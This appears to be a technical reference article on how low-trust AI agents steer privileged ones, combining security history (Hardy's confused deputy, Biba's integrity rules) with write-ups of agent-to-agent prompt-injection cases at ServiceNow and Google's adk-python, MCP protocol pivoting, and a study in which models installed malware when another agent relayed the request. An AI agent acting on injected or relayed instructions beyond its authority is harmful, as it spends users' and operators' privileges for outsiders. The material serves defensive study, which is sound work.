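# Detecting and preventing low-trust AI agents from steering high-trust ones

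## Trust, privilege and influence between AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that reads messages, makes a plan and acts on it through tools. A tool is any function outside the model that the model can call, such as an email search, a database query or a bank transfer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic setup as a model that calls tools in a loop on behalf of a human user. For example, a user might ask for a summary of what recent emails say about an event, saved to a file. The model searches the mailbox, reads the results, searches again if needed, and writes the file. Each result is added to the text the model is working from and affects its next call.

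Larger tasks often go to several agents. An orchestrator divides the task among sub-agents, which each carry out one part and report back, mostly in plain language. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, traces authority through five layers: the human user, the organisation that runs the system, the orchestrator, the sub-agents and the tools. Authority should start with the human and shrink as it passes down. Text also travels up the chain. An inbox at the bottom, for example, is something agents have permission to read, but it is full of text written by strangers. The review therefore separates the delegation graph, which shows who passed authority to whom, from the provenance graph, which shows where content came from.

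Text from strangers can be dangerous to a model because of prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV asking for approval. The model scoring the CV then approves it. Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers found a lasting fix because a database engine can keep the query and the data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

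An attacker who injects text into an agent working alone can use whatever powers that agent has. When agents work in a group, the one that reads the injected text may have no powers useful to the attacker, and the risk then depends on which other agents it can write to.

### Three properties that come apart

Privilege is the set of actions an agent is technically able or permitted to take. Trust level, called integrity in the older security literature, is how far anyone may rely on what the agent says, given where its inputs come from. Influence is the change a message causes in what its receiver does.

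Trust, privilege and influence often don't go together in AI agents. They are easy to confuse because, in an office, the person who signs the cheques is usually someone whose word counts. A payments agent that also reads outside email has high privilege and doubtful inputs. An agent that can only look things up in the company's own supplier register has almost no privilege, but its answers are about as reliable as the register. An invoice reader that can access only the inbox may determine the amount of every payment the firm makes, because another agent copies the figure from its summary.

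Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. The payments agent with the open inbox has all three. Splitting it into one agent that reads the email and another that pays makes both comply on paper, but the stranger's text, or a paraphrase of it, still reaches the agent that pays, now from inside the system. The split therefore doesn't break the whole route from untrusted input to harmful effect, which Meta tells developers to check for.

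### Hardy's compiler

These problems predate language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX. The engineers wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX, including the statistics file, STAT. The same directory held the billing records, in a file called BILL. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

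Hardy then goes through the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. If the compiler refused names in other directories, it would block users who have good reasons to send output elsewhere. If it refused anything in SYSX, it would block people with legitimate access who may want a file there. Refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files unprotected. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct, and it became wrong when the engineers added the licence, even though nobody changed that code.

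Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It runs with authority from both the user who invoked it and the licence, and it had no way to specify which it was using for each file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's own solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for BILL could not direct the output there.

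A confused deputy is a privileged program that misuses its own authority at the request of a party that lacks it. Surapani and colleagues find three differences when the deputy is an agent. Its decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt; the authority is spread over people, agents and services; and the request arrives as content inside a document or a tool's response instead of as an explicit call. The third difference causes the most trouble, because the request no longer arrives in a designated field, as the file name did at Tymshare. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that designers can limit the damage but should not expect to remove the confusion.

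### Biba's rule

Around the time of the Tymshare accident, Kenneth Biba wrote *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Its rule that low-integrity data must not affect high-integrity objects would forbid all problems of this kind. Under this rule, a program may read only what is at least as trustworthy as itself, and write only to what is at most as trustworthy as itself.

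A program *s* may read an object *o* only if *il(s)* ≤ *il(o)*, and may modify it only if *il(o)* ≤ *il(s)*, where *il* is the integrity level. When a program passes information from one object to another, the destination therefore ranks no higher than the program, and the program no higher than the source. It follows that information can't move to a higher integrity level, however many steps it passes through. A further axiom lets a program invoke only programs at or below its own level, which would cover one agent sending work to another.

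The report also separates direct threats from indirect ones, comparing them to attacking a person with a knife and poisoning their food. Injected text is an indirect threat, because nobody breaks into the privileged agent, which takes in the bad material during its ordinary work. MITRE notes that defending against indirect threats requires knowing, at each access, both where the information originally came from and the route it took.

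### The invoice example

The running example is a company with three agents. An invoice reader opens email from outside the company and extracts the details of each invoice. A coordinator, the orchestrator in this example, assigns work and passes results along. A payments agent can send money from the company's account. Someone emails in the name of a regular supplier to say that the supplier's bank account has changed, and attaches an invoice for 8,400 euros. The invoice reader reports the amount and the new account number to the coordinator, which forwards both to the payments agent.

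The reader should influence the amount, since that is its job, but it must not decide the destination account. That account comes from the supplier register, where an entry changes only after someone in the accounts department has phoned the supplier on a number the company already had.

Surapani and colleagues describe a very similar case. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out that the job was read-only. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and executes the payment. The downstream service can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that an outsider's text triggered the payment.

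Biba's rule would stop the theft. The email has low integrity and the company's account has high integrity, so the payments agent may not read anything derived from the email. But this means the agent receives neither the bogus account details nor the 8,400-euro amount, so it can't pay this supplier or any of the others.

Biba also worked out a softer version, the low-water mark, in which a program may read anything but its level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Under that version, the payments agent reads the report, drops to the level of the email, and loses the right to use the company's account, so again no payment is made. MITRE acknowledged that both versions have drawbacks. Strict integrity prevents a program from accessing many objects, while the low-water mark has "rather disagreeable behavior", with no recovery short of restarting the program.

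The low-water mark has recently returned in nearly its original form. David C recommends a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This is excellent advice for the invoice reader, but if the rule is applied all the way down the chain, the payments agent also loses the privileges it needs to make payments.

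A third policy in the MITRE report, the ring policy, lets programs read everything and forbids only direct writes to more trusted objects. Each program has to check what it reads for itself. A group of agents that can all message one another freely works roughly like this, except that a language model does the checking, and the model is the component that prompt injection manipulates.

If low-trust agents could not influence high-trust ones at all, a payment system would be safe but unable to pay anyone. With no restrictions, only a model's judgement would prevent a payment to a thief's account. A useful rule would let a low-trust agent influence the amount but not the account it goes to. However, both arrive in one message from one sender, possibly in the same sentence.

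### A working definition of steering

From here on, "steering" has a fixed meaning. The definition is a working one made for this reference, and no published source uses it in this form. A low-trust agent steers a privileged one when three conditions hold together:

1. There is a path. Information ran from the low-trust agent to the privileged action, directly or through other agents.
2. The action changed. The privileged agent did something other than it would have done without the message, or without the relevant part of it.
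3. There was no authority for the change. Nobody entitled to do so had let the low-trust agent decide the thing that changed.

Here *a* is the action taken with the message, *a′* is the action without it, and *D* is the set of details that the low-trust agent may decide. Steering means that a path exists and that *a* and *a′* differ in at least one detail outside *D*. For the invoice reader, *D* contains the amount, the invoice number and the due date, but not the destination account.

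Any of the conditions can fail while the others hold. If the payments agent receives the new account number but ignores it and pays the account in the register, there was a path but no change. If it pays 8,400 euros because the reader reported that amount, the message changed the action, but with full authority. If it garbles an account number without any message prompting it to, that is an ordinary error. Each condition also has to be checked differently. Message logs can establish a path, but establishing a change requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Neither method shows who was allowed to decide what, which can only be checked if someone has written the permissions down.

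Steering requires neither malice nor harm. If the supplier really has changed banks and the payments agent pays the new account based only on the reader agent's report, the reader has still steered it, even though the money went to the right place. The company was lucky that the email was genuine, because the payments agent could pay a thief the same way.

Without the authority condition, definitions of a confused deputy wrongly include intended behavior. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four facts: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. All four facts held at Tymshare when a user who was not allowed to write to STAT ran the compiler and the compiler wrote to STAT as a result, which is what the engineers wanted it to do.

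*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a test that misses in the other direction. It identifies a confused deputy when the agent can access a resource that the authenticated user who started the task cannot, as when an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. In the invoice case, the clerk who started the run is authorized to pay suppliers, so the test does not flag the theft, which would have to be classified as something else.

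### Steering and privilege escalation

The closest published concept is privilege escalation, as Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. For a user's query *q*, they define *T<sub>q</sub>* as the minimal set of actions that fulfils it, and they count any action outside *T<sub>q</sub>*, by any agent, as a privilege escalation. Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, along with their arguments, so paying the right sum to the wrong account is an escalation even if the task called for a payment. Ji, Wu and colleagues also built a defence system, SEAgent, around this definition.

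In their main demonstration, a user installs a web search agent from a third party. The search agent has no access to the door locks, but it can broadcast messages to every agent in the household system. When it broadcasts a request to unlock the front door, the smart lock agent unlocks it. Escalation and steering both cover this case and a subtler one, which the team ran against CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls from the user's words alone. The homeowner asked the system to grant access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. As in the bank account example, the system carried out the right steps in the right order, but text planted in the message replaced the ID.

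The two definitions differ in other cases. An unnecessary second look at an invoice is outside the minimal set of actions, so it is technically an escalation, though few companies would mind it. An agent's unprompted mistake is also outside the set, but Ji and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that agents escalate only when adversarial input prompts them. A message that leads the payments agent to withhold a payment it owes can be steering if nobody authorized the sender to make that decision. Ji and colleagues' definition covers the message if the task did not require it, but it does not cover the missing payment, because it counts actions taken outside the minimal set and not required actions left undone.

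The larger difficulty is knowing *T<sub>q</sub>* at all. Ji and colleagues call the set "oracle-defined and often not known in advance", meaning that an all-knowing judge would have to supply it. Christodorescu and colleagues show why with an example. A user tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 of a software project saying that the work is done. The agent should be allowed only to open that page and write in the comment box, but nobody could have listed those permissions before the user typed the request. Next the user asks for a summary of issue 745. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and reads that too, which the user didn't ask for but would probably welcome. In their view, this differs from an injection in where the prompting text came from and how large a change it caused.

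Guarding against steering requires a list of which agent may decide which consequential detail, and this list is shorter than *T<sub>q</sub>*. A company that pays invoices can write the list in an afternoon. For open-ended work, it is much less clear who would write it. Someone who tells an agent to triage support tickets has stated a goal, as Surapani and colleagues point out, and a goal gives a program nothing definite to check an action against.

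## How a less-privileged agent gets a more-privileged one to act

One of the best-documented cases of one agent steering another also involved a support ticket. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, reported that its researcher Aaron Costello had used a ticket to make a harmless agent recruit a more powerful one. Both agents were part of Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow. Organisations use ServiceNow to run help desks, among other things, so anyone who may open a ticket can put text in front of those agents.

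Costello's harmless agent asked a more privileged one for help. Researchers have since described less direct methods. An agent can post from an account that a gate treats as trusted, software can give the agent's text more authority when passing it on, and an instruction can cross from one communication protocol into another.

### Asking directly: ServiceNow's Now Assist

Now Assist agents can call on one another even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. When an agent can't finish a task alone, a background component that manages the work asks a second component, the Orchestrator, to find an agent that can. Three conditions have to hold, and by default they all do:

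- The underlying language model must support agent discovery. Customers could choose between two models at the time, and both supported it.
- The agents must belong to the same team. ServiceNow groups agents into one team automatically when a customer deploys them to the same chat assistant.
- The agent that gives the help must be "discoverable". ServiceNow applies that setting when a customer publishes an agent.

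By default, agents also run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, rather than those of whoever wrote the text in the ticket. That user's privileges therefore determine how much damage a planted message can do.

For his test, Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads, summarises and categorises incident tickets. The other can read, create and update tickets and similar records. Costello also created a low-privilege user account that could open tickets but not read anyone else's. From that account he opened a ticket whose description contained text meant for whichever agent read it.

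When the administrator had the first agent work on the low-privileged user's ticket, the agent got help from the record manager. The record manager read a second ticket, which the user had no right to see, and copied its contents into the first, where he could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an account the administrator role and to email the contents of records.

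All three conditions for steering hold here. The ticket had a path to the record manager through another agent, the record manager did something it would not otherwise have done, and nobody had authorized the ticket's author to decide which records to copy. The same kind of path let Ji and colleagues' search agent get a front door unlocked by broadcasting a request.

The access rules worked as written. They kept the low-privileged user out of the second ticket but let the agents in, because the agents were working for an administrator who could read everything. But as with Hardy's compiler, no rule checked the request against the rights of the person who wrote it.

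David C's rule of thumb, which ties a model's privileges to whoever wrote the text it reads, would have worked well here. If the lower privileges had followed the task from the first agent to the second, neither agent could have accessed the second ticket. The restriction would have interfered less with the agents' work than at the invoice company, because an agent that categorises a ticket rarely needs access to anything else.

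ServiceNow replied that it had intended the agents to behave this way, and it updated its documentation to make the risks clearer. Costello also describes the behavior as intended. The Hacker News quotes him as calling the discovery alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default options. ServiceNow's reply is a fair description of the feature, which exists so that agents can find help, but a weaker answer to the finding. ServiceNow presumably wanted an administrator's request, but not a stranger's ticket, to send agents looking for help, and none of the three conditions distinguishes between the two.

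AppOmni advises customers to make four changes:

- Run tools that change records or send email in supervised mode, so that a person reviews each action first.
- Leave off a system property that cancels this supervision. When it is on, an agent with even one autonomous tool runs all of its tools autonomously.
- Split agents into separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs.
- Monitor what agents do and say to one another, and look for departures from the original task.

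AppOmni sells a product for the last of these, but customers can make the other changes in ServiceNow's own settings. Putting the agents on separate teams is probably the most dependable measure, because it removes the path between the ticket reader and the record manager. AppOmni concedes that a redirected agent could still do anything its own team can do. Supervised mode depends on someone reading the approval requests carefully, and people who deploy agents to save time may not do that.

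Costello ran the attack on his own deployment, which shows that the defaults allow it but not how many customers were exposed. He told the press that organisations which don't examine their settings closely are "likely already at risk", but this is a vendor's guess.

### Posting from a trusted account: Google's adk-python

Unlike ServiceNow's agents, the agents in a case that Pillar Security published in August 2026 had no feature for finding one another, and nobody had set them up to communicate. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) examined google/adk-python, the public repository for a Google kit for building agents. Lisichkin works for Pillar, which is also a security vendor.

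The repository is on GitHub, where outsiders propose changes to the code in pull requests and report problems in issues. Owners can add workflows, which are automated jobs that start on events such as a new comment. Google's team ran AI agents inside such workflows.

One of them, a triage agent, could read, label and comment on pull requests from the public. More powerful agents were for maintainers only. A maintainer started one by mentioning it in a comment, and the rest of the comment became its prompt. A gate was supposed to let through only comments from members, collaborators and authors.

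Lisichkin noticed that the triage agent posted comments from adk-bot, an ordinary user account with collaborator status, rather than from the separate type of account GitHub has for bots. The triage agent's comments would therefore pass the gate. An outsider who could get it to write the right comment could start the maintainers' agent and supply its prompt.

He tried this in a replica of the setup, with one of his own accounts in place of adk-bot. The triage agent ignored the first text he planted but followed a later version and posted the comment. Because the comment carried a collaborator's name, it passed the gate and started the maintainers' agent. That agent had no limit on which tools it could use, so it could run commands on its host machine and read the workflow's access token there.

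The gate was a sensible attempt to enforce Biba's rule that a program may start only programs at or below its own level, but the level it used was wrongly based on the agent's account. The triage agent took in whatever the public sent it, yet it posted with the status of a trusted colleague. In the invoice company, the equivalent would be a payments agent that takes orders only from the accounts department, and an invoice reader that sends its reports from an accountant's mailbox.

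The message between the two agents was also easy to overlook because it was a public comment on a web page. A diagram of the messages the repository's agents were designed to exchange would not have connected the triage agent to the maintainers' agent.

The stolen token could write to issues and pull requests but could not change the code. Lisichkin found that its holder could edit other people's comments, dismiss reviews, and submit approving reviews in the name of GitHub's automation account. He worked out a scenario in which an attacker makes it look as if a colleague had requested a review of a harmful pull request and the review had approved it. A maintainer would still have to merge the change.

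Lisichkin reported the problem on 2 June 2026, and Google accepted the report the next day. On 9 July Google said that it had hardened the repository. Its reward panel gave him an honourable mention but no payment, explaining that a maintainer still had to merge the malicious change and that Google does not reward reports that need social engineering to compromise the software supply chain. That is a reasonable way to decide on a payment, but it concerns only the merge. The panel did not dispute that an outsider's text could start an agent that only maintainers had permission to start, so the steering was complete before anyone considered a merge.

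A second version of the problem appeared almost at once. The weekend after Lisichkin's initial discovery, the repository gained two new agent workflows:

- One analysed issues from outside users and posted comments as adk-bot.
- The other wrote code to fix an issue and opened a pull request with it, once a trusted person had asked for this in a comment.

The first could again get past the check protecting the second. The stakes were higher this time because the code-writing agent could reach adk-bot's own long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud account, and Lisichkin found ways around the filter on the agent's commands. His demonstration started with an issue that anyone could have opened and ended with the theft of the token.

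Lisichkin reported this on 5 June, and by 2 July the workflows were gone from the repository. On 16 July Google judged that the security impact was reduced because code goes through an internal import and review before reaching its codebase. It also confirmed that the cloud key had given access to services including Vertex AI, Google's platform for running AI models, in a project used only for managing GitHub. Google confirmed the fix on 21 July. When Lisichkin published on 3 August, he was still waiting for a decision on a reward.

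The main open question is what a thief could have done with adk-bot's token. The workflow declared permission to write to the code, but that permission applied to a different token, which the workflow did not use. Lisichkin could not establish from public information whether adk-bot's token allowed its holder to push code to the main branch. His timeline calls the token "broadly scoped", a stronger claim than his caveats support.

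Lisichkin also ran the first chain only in his replica. Another researcher had already got the triage agent on Google's own repository to post a phrase of his choosing, so the chain's first step worked there. The OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, classes the case as an incident and describes the harm as demonstrated. This is an overstatement, because Lisichkin demonstrated only a way to cause harm, which Google closed.

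### Was Google's the first case?

Pillar calls its finding "the first practical, real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation" in a production system. The ServiceNow finding is nine months older and fits most of that description. Costello used agents that ServiceNow ships to customers, left the discovery settings at their defaults, and got a weak agent to recruit a strong one.

Costello and Lisichkin both tested their attacks on systems they had set up for the purpose. Pillar could point out that Lisichkin found the weakness in a repository Google was running, which matters because it shows that a capable engineering team had made this mistake on a live project. But Costello's ServiceNow attack came first if a realistic test setup is enough. Requiring an attack on a live system would rule out the first Google chain as well.

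The claim to be first holds only if it means the first published case of this weakness in a named organisation's live agents, and only if nobody published an earlier one. Security vendors benefit from being first, so the claim warrants some caution. The two findings are more valuable together because they come from systems with no obvious design in common, a commercial help-desk product and an open-source project's automation.

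### Gaining rank on the way

In both cases so far, the attacker used text to exploit someone else's permissions. Attackers can also get a model to give their text more weight. Developers train models to give the most weight to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, then to the user's messages, and the least to what tools return, such as the contents of a file or web page.

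*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that when one agent delegates to another, untrusted content can reach the sub-agent ranked as a user instruction. This happens because the software that prepares the sub-agent's input drops the record of where the content came from. An automated reviewer that relies on the same ranking can then mistake the content for the user's approval.

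At the invoice company, the coordinator would receive the sentence about the new bank account as part of an email, but the payments agent would receive it as if the clerk had typed it. The payments agent could then follow its training perfectly and still pay the thief. Better training in whom to obey would not help, because the sentence's source is already mislabeled when the model reads it. This problem differs from a model's tendency to believe other agents too easily, which researchers have measured in separate experiments.

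### Crossing from one protocol to another

Agents increasingly communicate through published standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data through programs called MCP servers. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. Many systems use both, although the protocols' designers worked separately.

In his preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argues that an attacker can get in through either MCP or A2A and exploit the trust between them to gain abilities that only the other protocol offers. He presents three scenarios. In one, an agent reached through MCP passes its trust along through A2A. In another, a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one over A2A to gain access to tools. In the third, text that arrived through one protocol affects what an agent does in the other.

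*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a later Internet-Draft by the same researcher, describes the attack step by step. An Internet-Draft is a working paper submitted to the body that develops internet standards. First, an instruction enters content that an agent is processing, and the agent calls a tool against an internal service. The agent then delegates a task to a second agent, which "inherits the originating agent's trust". Finally, the second agent interacts with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

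The delegation step is the one that could produce steering as defined here. The draft describes that step in one sentence and leaves the whole pattern as "an area for further analysis". The draft's test results come from running a scanner for flaws in individual MCP servers on purpose-built test servers, and don't involve a chain of agents.

In October 2026 Mohiuddin published an update that attracted much more attention. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Mohiuddin's account that five organisations fixed a flaw after hearing from him: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate, and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Mohiuddin says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved findings.

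The flaw is called server-side request forgery. An MCP server fetches a web address supplied by an agent without checking where it leads. If the server can reach internal systems that are closed to outsiders, whoever controls the address can contact those systems through the server. This closely resembles what happened at Tymshare, with a web address in place of a file name.

Google's case is the best documented because there is a public advisory. According to it, the web client in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases did not restrict redirects to other addresses or check the final destination. The flaw has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10 and affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a defence against addresses that change after a check, and it credited Mohiuddin.

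A similar flaw at the security company Rapid7 scored only 2.7, and the company fixed it in September, according to *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* on the French developer site Developpez.

Mohiuddin predicted in May that if the problem was structural, teams with no code or owner in common would all make the same mistake. He now considers the prediction confirmed, and the JPMorgan case supports him. By his account, JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, one that checked addresses against an approved list and one that fetched from any address. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the flaw did not come with the borrowed code.

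But the prediction was about a flaw in servers, and the fixes confirm only that flaw. Each fix can matter in a system with one agent and one badly written server. An MCP server is not itself an agent, and fooling it is an ordinary confused-deputy attack. Some press coverage missed this. Developpez wrote that in every case an attacker could make one agent pass malicious instructions to others, and Infobae reported much the same. Google's advisory describes a web client that follows redirects, not one agent persuading another.

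Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, doubts that protocol pivoting is a new kind of attack. He considers it essentially a form of prompt injection, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to one another through MCP") on the Russian technology site iXBT. He seems to be right about the flaws that organisations have fixed so far, in which an attacker plants text, a model follows it, and a server fails to check an address. An unnamed analyst quoted by Developpez also says the underlying flaws are old and their remedies haven't changed in twenty years, but credits Mohiuddin with giving the pattern a name that defenders can use.

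The objection is weaker against the full chain in the Internet-Draft. Prompt injection explains why the first agent misbehaves, but not why the second accepts the result as a legitimate request from a peer agent. That depends on what information the delegated task includes about its origin and the authority behind it, and Developpez notes that trust and authorisation often get lost in such a transition. If someone demonstrates the full chain on a real system, a separate defence against this loss will be needed. For now, the case for protocol pivoting between agents rests on an argument about how the protocols are designed.

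### Which check failed

Infobae reports that researchers consider such chains hard to notice because every agent in them may be working as designed. Most of the checks examined the party closest to the action, such as the administrator, the collaborator account or the apparent user, but the attacker was at least one step further back.

| Route | What enters | Check that fails | What comes out | Evidence |
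|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request (ServiceNow) | Text in a ticket from a user with few rights | Access rules test the rights of the user who started the task and ignore the ticket's author | A stronger agent copies a record that the author may not read | AppOmni ran the attack on its own deployment |
| Borrowed identity (adk-python) | Text in a public pull request or issue | The gate tests which account posted the comment and ignores what caused the post | A maintainer-only agent runs on an outsider's prompt | Lisichkin ran the first chain in a replica, and Google fixed the repository |
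| Change of rank | Untrusted content inside a delegated task | The model and the reviewer rely on a rank that no longer matches the content's origin | A sub-agent treats the content as the user's instruction | He and colleagues reproduced it in coding agents |
| Crossing protocols, full chain | An instruction in content that a tool-using agent reads | The second agent accepts the first agent's standing without checking where the task came from | The second agent acts under the first agent's identity | Syed describes it, without a demonstration on a live system |
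| Crossing protocols, confirmed flaw | A web address that an agent passes to an MCP server | The server does not check where the address leads | The server contacts internal systems | Google's advisory, and four more fixes that Mohiuddin reports through Stanciuc |

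## How models treat messages from other agents

In both the ServiceNow and the Google case, a model had the last chance to refuse. ServiceNow's record manager could have questioned why an agent that sorts tickets needed the contents of a second ticket, and Google's maintainer-only agent could have ignored an odd comment. How likely a model is to refuse depends on what its developer tells it about other agents, how it is trained, and how the system presents their messages.

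### What developers tell models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and default guidelines. Tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text have no authority, so a model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to them.

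Messages from other agents have no authority level of their own. Every message has one of five roles (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), and a developer who connects two agents has to pick one for the messages between them. The invoice reader's report has no authority if it reaches the payments agent as a tool output, but it has as much authority as the clerk if it arrives as a user message. Developers can easily choose the user role, because OpenAI reserves it for what people type but also calls it "a catch-all for data". They can mark text inside a user message as untrusted, but they have to remember to do it. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, warns them not to put untrusted text in developer messages, which outrank the user's.

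The rules on delegation mostly cover what an agent passes to its sub-agents. An agent that delegates part of a task must make sure that its sub-agents keep to the scope the user agreed to and stop if the user cancels the work. The closest rule for text that sub-agents send back is that a model should ask before doing anything that could do significant harm if it can't tell where an instruction came from. OpenAI gives the example of a user who tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, which an attacker has changed to include turning off two-factor authentication. The model should notice that this is a strange security measure, and ask. A fraudulent change to a supplier's bank account would be harder to notice, because suppliers do sometimes change banks.

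In October 2025, OpenAI also clarified that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This is sensible, since a coding agent that ignored every instruction in an error message would soon get stuck. But the model must still judge which parts of a report the user would want it to act on. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no changes about messages between agents.

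Anthropic has a related ranking of the parties its Claude models answer to, which He and colleagues call "explicitly non-strict". They find that both companies' rules limit how far text may direct the model according to its apparent source. Both sets of rules therefore depend on the system labelling the source correctly, which coding agents have failed to do when one agent delegates to another.

### Training models to rank instructions

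Models may not follow a published ranking, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. Training models to weigh system prompts, user messages and tool outputs differently goes back to 2024, when Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instruction a model should obey when two conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises later work for relying on only those three labels for message sources. The labels are fixed during training, so a developer can't add a new one for a particular system.

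Three labels are too few for a group of agents. The payments agent might receive messages from a clerk, a coordinator, the supplier register and an agent that reads outside email, and all but the clerk's could arrive as tool outputs of the same rank. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* bases an instruction's privilege on how far the system's designer trusts its source, which would at least let the designer rank the register above the email agent.

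*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives a more formal account. Each message *m* has a privilege level *ℓ(m)*, and any two levels can be compared. In a context *C* (all the messages so far), the instruction component of *m*, *ψ<sub>I</sub>(m, C)*, is the behaviour that the message calls for. Its data component, *ψ<sub>D</sub>(m, C)*, is content for the model to process without acting on it. The same words can be pure data in one context and a directive in another. In prompt injection through a tool, the model lets a directive from a low-privilege message compete with higher-privilege instructions.

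This describes the search agent's request to the smart lock well, but it fits the invoice case poorly. A report that the supplier has a new account number need not contain any instruction, and nothing in it conflicts with the clerk's request to pay the supplier. The harm comes from the data in the report, which a rule for settling conflicts between instructions doesn't cover. The payments agent should also believe the reader about the amount but not about the account, so no single privilege level for the reader's message would be right.

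Training probably helps against text that openly tells a model what to do. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 showed better resistance to direct prompt injection, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user. Requests from other agents are a different problem, and the best-known test of them predates GPT-5.6.

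### One request, three senders

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether 18 models would install malware on the computer they were running on. The team delivered the harmful request in three ways. In the first, the user typed it. In the second, the team hid it in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an innocent user's question. In the third, one agent read the hidden text but couldn't use the computer's command line, so it passed the job to a second agent that could.

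Seventeen of the 18 models installed the malware when the user asked, 15 when the request was in a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. The request from another agent worked even on Llama 4, which had resisted both of the other attacks, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, which had resisted the one in the document. The innocent user still received a correct answer to the original question and saw no sign that anything was wrong.

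These percentages are the share of models that installed the malware at least once. The team tried six versions of the request on each model, up to three times each, so a model could refuse 17 times out of 18 and still count as vulnerable. That low threshold matters less for the result about other agents than it might seem, because one version of the request worked on every model when an agent passed it on. The most effective version hidden in a document worked on 77.8% of models.

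A bigger problem is what the team concluded from the comparison. They say that their design can "isolate mutual trust in inter-agent communication as the sole relevant factor", but at least two other things changed along with the sender:

- **The receiver's job.** Its standing instructions said that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations, and running what they sent was its only task. An agent with that job may obey because obeying is the job, whoever sends the request.
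- **The wording.** The user's message and the document surrounded the command with pushy text meant to override the model's caution. The first agent removed this text and passed on the bare command. Some models may have refused the earlier versions because the pushy text looked suspicious.

A further test by the same team suggests that the agent's task matters a great deal. They gave three of the models a tool that could only check whether another machine was responding, then supplied an address with a harmful command attached. All three models passed the full text to the tool, and the command ran, when it came from the user or a document, but none did when it came from another agent. The receiving agent picked out the address, which was all its task required, and dropped the rest. If models simply trusted other agents more than users, the attack through another agent should have worked at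 least as well as the other two. With a file-search tool that could also run commands, that attack worked on all three models again.

Lupinacci and colleagues sum up the models' behaviour as "capability implies permission", and their evidence supports that explanation better than a special trust in other agents. A test to separate the two explanations would send the same bare command to the same receiver with the same job, and change only whether it came from a user or an agent. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The setup is still realistic, since many systems have a sub-agent whose whole job is to carry out what the orchestrator sends.

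### When an agent recognises the danger

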